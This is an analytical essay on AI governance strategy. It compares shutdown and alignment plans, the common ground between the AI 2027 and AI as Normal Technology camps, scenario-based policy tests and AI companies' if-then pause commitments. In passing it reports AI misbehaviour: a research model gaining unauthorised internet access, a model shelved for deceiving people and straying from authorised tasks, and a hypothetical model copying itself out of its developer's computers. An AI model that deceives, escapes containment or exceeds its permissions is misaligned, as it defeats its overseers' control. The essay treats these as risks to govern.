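A rough calculation shows how much depends on the first point. Suppose two strategists agree that alignment is hard, that ten years of work under Plan A has an even chance of solving it, and that a thirty-year shutdown would certainly be enough. Suppose also that any agreement that breaks early ends in failure. If an agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it lasts ten years about 60 percent of the time and thirty years about 21 percent of the time, so Plan A succeeds about 30 percent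 of the time and the shutdown about 21 percent. If the yearly chance of collapse is 2 percent, Plan A succeeds about 41 percent of the time and the shutdown about 55 percent. The two strategists could therefore share every belief about AI and still choose different plans because they disagree about how likely a treaty is to collapse.

Political judgments like these also affect whether there would be any agreement. Mowshowitz quotes some commentators who think that China would accept equality with the United States in AI but never a treaty that kept it in second place, and that American leaders would insist on staying ahead. He concedes that if they are right, there may be no terms both countries would sign, but he notes that many agreements looked impossible until governments wanted them badly enough.

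Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that extra years would help in the way the group hopes. He calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects that people using AI assistants to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Honest researchers, he thinks, would conclude that modern methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, but he thinks people would be unlikely to listen. He still does not oppose trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown. The group says that Plan S might be better than its own proposal. Soares and the group could therefore both support inspecting data centers as a first step, while disagreeing about whether anyone would stop if the results were bad.

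## Published AI proposals meant to work in every scenario

Soares and the AI Futures Project could both support inspecting data centers because both expect superintelligence soon. Several groups have asked what would help in every scenario, to find measures that would also satisfy people who don't expect superintelligence soon. A list of such measures is useful only if they still make sense when a forecast turns out to be wrong and go beyond what everyone was already willing to do.

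### An essay by two opposing camps

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and soon far surpasses people. That month the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

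Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, attended a workshop that July with Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay from conversations with both sides, and Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped revise it. The magazine Asterisk published the essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November.

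In their shared forecasts, the six writers use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work unsupervised and coordinate at least as well as the most able people, but faster and more cheaply. All six expect AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. In that period, they expect people to move to other tasks when AI takes over one, and research to speed up only moderately because some other step will hold it back. They think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. They expect that in early 2029 people will still do most jobs and AI will not be able to discover new science independently. They also think AI might match experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029.

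AI 2027 accepted the date "only barely". Its authors' median estimates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

The two camps also agreed that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their own framework will have failed in that case. Displaced workers could not move to new tasks, because the AI would learn those better too. This is a small concession for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would need a long period of feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace of development. The conclusion also follows almost directly from the definition of strong AGI, and the essay leaves open most of what governments should do if it arrives that soon.

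Most of the shared policies apply now. The six agree that AI companies should disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test models during and after training. They agree that the law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers, that governments should hire people who understand the technology, and that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that governments should watch for any company making rapid progress in secret by automating its own research.

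Much of this was common ground before the workshop. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called for transparency, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long reply to them, had noted the overlap and called them "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

Narayanan and Kapoor took a bigger step when they agreed that rapid progress inside a company could be catastrophic if nobody outside knew about it. They had previously argued that the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly affect AI's benefits and risks, because these come mainly from deployment.

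Even assuming strong AGI, the two sides disagree about whether safeguards other than alignment would be enough. All six people think alignment is unsolved and that every AI system should be treated as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on other safeguards, such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. The AI 2027 team accepts this approach for weaker systems, and concedes in its reply that such controls might work indefinitely if AI never became very capable. But it expects them to fail against AI that is much more intelligent than people. It argues that a good password stops an ordinary thief but not a foreign intelligence service, and that an agency facing such an opponent also has to make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy.

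Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and advances in AI also make deception easier to detect. The two camps therefore agree about what would work if AI stays weak, but not if it becomes strong, when a mistake would matter most.

### Whether the policies needed the forecasts

The six had expected that AI would not work by itself for long periods before strong AGI, but new evidence soon cast doubt on that forecast. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the British Government Office for Science, cites METR's measurements of how long a software task leading models can complete unaided about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The report cautions that these figures do not imply that AI can work as autonomously on other kinds of tasks.

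The forecast about science is most likely to fail in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. An AI system that found an important proof largely by itself would do something all six writers expected AI to be unable to do in early 2029. They could keep the forecast by limiting it to sciences that need experiments, since Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow progress depends on knowledge that people gain from real-world trials, such as drug tests.

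Few of the shared policies depended on these forecasts. Audits, disclosure and whistleblower protection are useful whether AI proves theorems in 2026 or 2036. But the time needed to prepare them matters more. If a government needs three years to recruit and train inspectors and starts in 2026, it can be ready for strong AGI in 2030 but not in 2028.

The rule against AI control of critical systems is based on nobody yet being able to show that AI is trustworthy, and an AI producing a brilliant proof does not change that. Better AI does make the rule harder to follow, because the people who obey it give up more. Of the shared policies, the endorsement of diffusion is the most vulnerable to a wrong forecast. It accompanied a forecast that industries would hand over tasks slowly, as they became convinced that AI was reliable. A faster handover would leave less time to notice mistakes.

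Because both camps made the shared forecasts, their success or failure would be only weak evidence about which camp is right. Faster progress than the six writers expected would probably favor the AI 2027 camp a little, since it had only barely accepted the date for strong AGI. The six said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish the two futures. A contingent plan would need such measurements.

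### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor had also explained why agreement would be limited. Some measures that protect people against a superintelligence do harm if AI is normal, and vice versa. Their main example is nonproliferation, or policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as export controls on chips, licenses to build models and bans on publishing model weights. If a superintelligence is coming, these policies help because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. If AI is normal, they concentrate the market and leave everybody dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, like those that let computer worms spread through the many Windows machines of the 2000s. They also deny most researchers the deep access that safety work requires.

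Their alternative is resilience, which means being able to absorb harm and recover from it. Measures for resilience include stronger defenses for hospitals and power grids, but also competition between AI companies and the release of open models, which could make a superintelligence harder to control. They conclude that compromise "is unlikely to work".

The illustrative numbers below show when they would be right. The numbers cover two versions of a half measure because the answer depends on how well the measure works.

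| Policy | AI is normal | Superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Spread AI widely | 100 | 20 |
| Strict limits | 60 | 70 |
| Half measure that leaks | 75 | 25 |
| Half measure that holds | 85 | 50 |

If only the first two policies are available, strict limits become the better choice when the probability that superintelligence is near passes about 44 percent. The half measure that leaks is not the best choice at any probability, because it gives up much of the benefit of open competition and still lets dangerous systems spread. The half measure that holds is the best of the four between about 33 and 56 percent. So a moderate restriction can be the best choice only if it provides a good share of the protection that a strict one would.

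In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor think controls on the spread of AI would not work as well as nuclear controls have, because a bomb needs enriched uranium and AI has no comparable bottleneck. They put the gap between the best models and those available to the public at a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict more and more, until it was deciding what AI research people could publish.

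The AI Futures Project calls the supposed choice between open models and safety a strawman. Its members do not want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and they expect those companies to reach dangerous abilities long before open developers do. They think that limits on the largest companies, or a treaty between the United States and China, would reduce both the danger of misaligned AI and the concentration of power, and that a partial restriction can work if it is well aimed.

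This answers the objection about open models but not the whole argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also count export controls and licenses as nonproliferation. By that definition, the group's later plan, *AI 2040*, is nonproliferation too, since it would place nearly all AI chips under inspection. Accepting a takeoff speed would not settle whether such limits could stay effective for long without growing stricter, because that also depends on chips, software and governments.

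The camps also disagree about what to do when no measure suits both futures. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has comparable past events or a precise model from which to estimate that probability. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They sort resilience policies into four groups and call the first three "no regret". These three protect institutions such as the free press, build the expertise and cooperation that other measures need, and provide direct aids such as early warning systems and incident reports. The fourth group contains open models and competition between regulators. They recommend pursuing these cautiously for now, while becoming better prepared to change course.

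That is a contingent plan whose default suits normal AI, and choosing a default involves at least an implicit judgment about likelihood. In the table, someone who spreads AI widely until the evidence changes is acting as though superintelligence is less than 44 percent likely, or less than 33 percent if a half measure would hold. The default is also hard to reverse, since nobody can recall a published model. Restrictions can be easier to lift. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the American government tried to control encryption software and gave way after court rulings. But they also say that terrorism with dynamite led to a surveillance system that kept expanding.

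The AI Futures Project replies that people make decisions about nuclear war using probabilities that are just as disputed. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. In March 2020, some commentators thought the case for a global pandemic was too speculative to act on, because the virus had not yet spread as widely elsewhere as in Wuhan. The group argues that being very uncertain about a danger is not a reason to act as if it didn't exist. When there are trade-offs, it wants people to weigh them against the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has faced, which brings the two camps back to arguing about probabilities and stakes.

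People can also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor's policies while disagreeing with their reasons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of AI deeply wrong but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that adversaries are improving their ability to attack, so Western countries must not slow down their defenses. This incompletely theorized agreement might break down over open models, which anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor favor releasing them, while the essay wants the West to keep control over the direction of AI.

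### Twenty measures for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, searched more systematically in *AI Preparedness*, which uses five scenarios. In Plateau, AI progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for strategic advantage. In Diplomacy, an incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development.

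The researchers started with more than forty measures for strengthening Europe's position. Seven staff members separately rated each measure from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and assessed how it would perform in each scenario. They also said how confident they were in recommending it and chose their ten favorites. The researchers kept twenty measures that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and to how often a measure was chosen as a favorite. They flagged a measure as controversial if at least three of the seven saw a serious risk in a particular scenario or thought its value depended heavily on which scenario occurred. A flag alone did not remove a measure.

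The study proposes unifying Europe's capital markets, paying government AI experts nearly as much as industry does, relaxing planning rules for data centers in special zones, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and funding basic research on AI safety. It rates unifying capital markets as very urgent but difficult, with low political feasibility. Unified markets would matter most if AI development required enormous sums, as in the Big AI and Arms Race scenarios, but they would still help companies adopt AI in the Plateau scenario.

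A measure that helps in every scenario still may not be a good use of money. Suppose one measure is worth 5 points in all five scenarios, and another costs the same but is worth 40 points in Takeoff and nothing elsewhere. The second has the higher expected value if Takeoff is more than 12.5 percent likely, but searching for measures that help everywhere would exclude it and keep the first. The first would have a regret of 35 points in Takeoff, so it might not count as robust if robustness is judged by regret. The study did not compare measures in this way.

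The researchers acknowledge that they left out important measures that suit only one scenario or face severe political obstacles. None of the twenty proposals would pause AI development or give anyone the power to order a pause, though one would build technology for verifying international agreements. Someone who fears a takeoff might think the power to halt AI development is the most important thing a government could prepare. A second list, of measures to prepare now and use only if a particular scenario arrives, would help fill this gap. Preparing these measures would have some drawbacks in the other scenarios, but usually much smaller ones than carrying them out.

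Another problem is that the staff judged each measure separately, and the study says its method does not capture how the measures affect one another. Yet it warns governments against adopting only some of the measures, because missing parts would undermine the whole. For instance, a proposed European AI research center would need the computing power that the special zones are meant to attract. If the measures depend on each other this much, the researchers should have tested the whole package in each scenario, along with the incomplete versions that governments are more likely to adopt.

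All seven judges also worked for the same organization and were looking for ways to strengthen Europe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with opposing goals. Someone who wants to slow AI down could accept all five scenarios and still oppose the data centers.

### Shared scenarios and shared aims

The British government lets its departments choose their own policies and gives them a common set of scenarios to test those policies against. The Government Office for Science built the scenarios from six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people adopt it, its effect on jobs and how far countries cooperate. In Slow Burn, progress slows and people give AI limited autonomy. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but cheap open models spread and so do attacks. In Augmented Growth, AI matches most people at most mental tasks,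 but humans stay in charge of most work. In Transformation Economy, AI also matches most people at most mental tasks, and it replaces large numbers of workers. In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at almost everything, and misaligned systems gain influence during an arms race.

The scenarios deliberately omit any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. For example, the joint essay's rule against AI control of critical systems would require giving up little in Slow Burn, where AI has limited autonomy anyway, and would address one of the main dangers in Take-Off. The rule would be hardest to keep in Transformation Economy, because organizations that adopt AI slowly fall behind their competitors. An official could conclude that the rule needs enforcement, and probably agreement with other countries, before the economic pressure builds up.

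The report deliberately omits estimates of how likely each scenario is, but some of its findings imply judgments about likelihood. One finding is that a few large companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI until 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level, so a reader who believes the finding has a reason to disregard the scenario.

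Take-Off also combines rapid progress, misaligned systems and poor international cooperation. If a policy fails there, an official cannot tell which of the three caused it. No scenario combines such rapid progress with well-aligned AI or with strong cooperation, either of which might call for a different policy. At the lower end of the range, in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 still struggles to produce novel insights. Departments could also test their policies against a future in which AI is excellent at mathematics but slow at experimental science.

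*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, RAND, 2026) looks for agreement about aims. It argues that humanity can realize the benefits of AI only under two interdependent conditions. People must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers must have a security arrangement stable enough to let them build such a world. In a summary for Fudan University, Yuan (2026) highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they lose the capacity for self-determination.

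Both governments could sincerely accept that aim and still race, if each believed that losing the race was the most likely way to lose its independence. Agreement on an aim is informative when the aim rules something out. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rule out more. They advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or restricting the pace of progress. Their measures include making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Such measures can affect which scenario occurs, since a rival might see the new military capabilities as preparation for an attack and speed up its own program.

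Proposals to build government capacity early also require some agreement about probabilities, though not much. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start building institutions to oversee transformative AI before it arrives, because building them will take years. Its first premise is that such AI is a real possibility within ten years. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent can accept this premise, as can someone who puts it at 90 percent, but someone who puts it at one in a million has little reason to pay for the institutions.

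### Writing out how a policy would help

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a test for plans of this kind. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor is following its own interests. If nobody can write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

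The test can show that a proposal is mostly agreeable words. A supporter of "democratic, multinational" AI development might have nothing to write about who would build the system or who would vote on it. The test can also show that a plan stops too early. People who want America to beat China to AGI must say what America would do with a one-year lead while China rushed to catch up. The group used the test to find a mistake in its own plan, in which the United States and China agreed to a pause before either could check that the other was complying. The group then added an urgent program to develop the technology for checking compliance, which changed which policies it wanted first.

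Another of the group's examples is a law making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Suppose a company's AI speeds up its research fiftyfold, the company is unsure whether the system is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may risk losing control of its AI rather than give up its lead, and the threat of a lawsuit will hardly affect that decision. The group accepts that liability could still help in other scenarios, for example by discouraging the release of products that criminals could misuse. But supporters of the law should ask how likely those scenarios are, and how much they had to contrive them to make the law matter.

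Passing the test is therefore not enough to justify a policy. The group also warns that a writer may become too attached to one story or overestimate its likelihood, and recommends writing several. A lone author may also make the other characters too cooperative. Exercises in which different people play the companies and governments reduce this problem, because each player has a reason to disrupt the others' plans.

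The joint essay's list works well in a scenario with normal AI. For example, a company might report that its new model is good at finding weaknesses in software, and hospitals and power companies could then repair their systems before criminals attack. The information helps because many people can act on it separately, with powers they already have.

The same policies have a different result in the story about the fiftyfold speed-up. Auditors report that the system may be misaligned, a whistleblower confirms their report, and officials have the expertise to understand both. But the company has a rival two months behind, and none of the listed policies gives anyone the power to make both the company and its rival stop. Creating that power in advance would reopen the dispute over nonproliferation.

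The list is not trivial, because some of the people who would have to pay for it or comply with it do not support it. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps wanted. Agreement among experts had removed one obstacle to these measures, but apparently not the main one. Narayanan and Kapoor blame a political system in which too many people can block a decision.

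In the more dangerous scenario, the list's value depends on whether anyone would act on the auditors' findings. In the earlier example, proceeding scores 100 if alignment is easy and 20 if it is hard, while halting at once scores 70 and 60. Suppose audits and expertise alone lower the score by 1 point. If nobody can order a halt, the government gets 99 or 19, which is worse than proceeding without them either way. If a bad finding has a one in four chance of leading to a timely halt, through an emergency law or a company's own decision, the average score when alignment is hard rises to 29. Audits are then better than proceeding without them for anyone who thinks hard alignment is more than 10 percent likely. The official who puts it at exactly 10 percent would be indifferent between the two, and the one who puts it at 80 percent would still prefer to halt at once. Both had been willing to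 give up 3 points for audits that came with the power to stop.

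## Observed practice: AI commitments triggered by evidence

An audit is more useful if someone has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result. Since 2023, several AI companies have tried to do this by publishing if-then commitments. Each company promises that if it finds a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will add certain safeguards and hold the model back until those safeguards are ready. By the end of 2026, companies had revised these promises several times and paused some of their work, so we can compare what they promised with what they did.

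### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and using a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model must release it only in ways that reliably prevent even determined users from getting this advice, and store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A company that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests show that the tripwire is near.

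The ideal test would compare novices trying to build a real weapon with the model's help against novices working without it, but nobody can run it safely. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen, but such trials are slow and expensive, so companies mostly rely on questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, although one that does well could still be harmless. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the company acts when the ability seems near, before it is clearly present.

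The commitment appeals to people with different forecasts because they expect it to cost different amounts. Suppose the tests cost a company $5 million, and the safeguards and delay would cost another $200 million if a model reached the tripwire. An executive who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of that expects to pay $9 million. A colleague who puts the chance at 80 percent expects to pay $165 million, but thinks the protection is worth it. Both can sign in good faith, unlike the parties to some contingent contracts, because the trigger describes the danger itself.

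The two executives can still disagree about when to start building the safeguards, because preparation takes time. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, some participants preferred a conditional pause, which would begin when tests showed that a model was dangerous, to an immediate one. They argued that researchers would have more capable models to study during the pause, that clearer evidence of danger would make people willing to prolong it, and that nobody would have to give up something they were already doing. They conceded that an immediate pause would be harder for companies to game and less likely to come too late. One critic replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments would have to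 start negotiating before the trigger was met.

### How companies rewrote their pause conditions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its safeguards.

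The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed many of its triggers. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. The first version had called for stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In the second, this ability only prompted further tests, because Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level first considered, did not justify those safeguards. The company also tested models less often and dropped a fixed numerical buffer, which it thought the science of testing could not yet support. But it replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, which placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed.

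On May 22, 2025, Anthropic applied one of its security standards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, but it could not rule this out. A rule written beforehand therefore led to a burdensome safeguard, although Anthropic had weakened the standard eight days earlier by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders.

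Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said making such promises alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot follow the industry recommendations alone. It has promised to delay only in some situations, which depend on competitors and involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

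| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying as needed |
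| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations outside the table, but does not promise to. A close race is also the most likely situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

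Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the least careful companies in the lead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if every company proceeds, 4 percent if they all pause, and 11 percent if only Anthropic pauses. Anthropic should then pause only if the others will. Someone who agrees with Anthropic about how dangerous the model is could still want the old promise back if they think a lone pause would cut the risk to 8 percent, perhaps by alarming governments into acting.

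People also disagree about what the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, a defender of the change conceded that Anthropic had let people think it was binding itself to keep its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him this more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no AI company's safety promises. A commitment that the company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome is worth much less to a worried person than to a skeptic, who never expected the company to have to keep it.

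OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated the danger of each model as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower. A revision in April 2025 kept just the high and critical levels. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

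### What prompted the pauses of 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios reported the pause alongside a plan to rewrite the company's safety rules, which suggests that the existing rules had not been adequate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause was prompted by an incident rather than a score on a capability test, so it looks like a judgment made at the time that something had gone wrong.

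The September pause left OpenAI better able to stop next time. The company now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Someone still has to order a halt, but these measures are useful whatever the reason for it.

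OpenAI came closest to acting on a trigger set in advance when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI gave up a planned release because the model failed to meet a standard in testing, which is how an if-then commitment should work. It is less clear whether OpenAI had set the passing threshold before it saw the results. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

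Anthropic's biology tests that month led to no pause because the company judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic already treated an earlier model as having reached it. The higher one concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred relevant specialists. Deciding whether a model can replace such a specialist takes a good deal of judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened, and a buffer protects people only if models cross it slowly enough for somebody to notice.

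On November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which roughly means that AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in a revised prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for the company to keep comprehensive logs of AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and submit its risk reports to outside review. The policy would also require a delay if Anthropic had a clear lead, or if all its competitors were more careful.

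Twenty days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company's leaders made both decisions voluntarily, having recently removed the rule that might have required them.

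Deciding case by case has advantages. OpenAI could respond to an escape onto the internet whether or not a framework listed it, and Anthropic stopped when its own policy probably did not require it to. But outsiders cannot predict such decisions, so a rival cannot safely make its own restraint depend on them. Such decisions also require executives to see the danger at the time, whereas a commitment is supposed to work even when they would prefer not to see it.

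### Building the means to slow down

A company that pauses alone soon loses its lead, so some people have asked governments to make a joint slowdown possible. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone can want these tools without wanting to use them yet, just as the officials in the earlier example could agree to build the capacity to halt.

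Amodei wanted companies to start slowing down sooner. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. When a company trained a much stronger model, it would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

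Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is far too small. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI needs six more generations to improve itself to a much higher level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

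David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics had raised a similar suspicion about Anthropic's June statement. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), pointed out that a pause would be convenient for a company that would keep earning billions in revenue. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that skeptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

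The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Risk assessments and audits cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so they burden the small one more. A power to block training could favor companies with friends in government. The waiting period, however, would mainly restrain the leading companies and give the others time to catch up. In its policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A legislature could reduce the risk of capture by limiting the rules to the most capable models and letting an independent body apply them. If a company would profit from a rule, that is a reason to check the argument for the rule carefully, but it doesn't show that the rule would fail.

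Even a government with these powers would need to know what others planned to do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that company frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and hardly consider how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. One of its examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself. It would be unclear how dangerous the model was, and the people responsible for responding might be discussing the problem for the first time.

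Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and each company, cloud provider, infrastructure operator and government agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority running the registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts before an emergency. For example, it might find that a cloud provider planned to cut off an escaped model only at the developer's request, while the developer planned to wait for a government order. Those who filed could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred.

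The registry asks participants to say what they would do in a scenario, and they don't have to agree on how likely it is. But Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a precise public plan limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. They might file vague plans or promise only what they already intended to do. Bonds would help with this only if somebody could decide whether a trigger had occurred, and deciding that has been the hardest part of the company commitments.

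### Setting a threshold and deciding when a model has crossed it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates the difficulty. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet it. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would also meet it, if automation were plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend seemed likely to bring even greater acceleration. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement.

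Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose good ideas had become so hard to find that progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold without AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic revised its policy on July 8, 2026 to clarify that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that feeds on itself. Someone who worries mainly about how much of the research humans still understand might have chosen the opposite rule.

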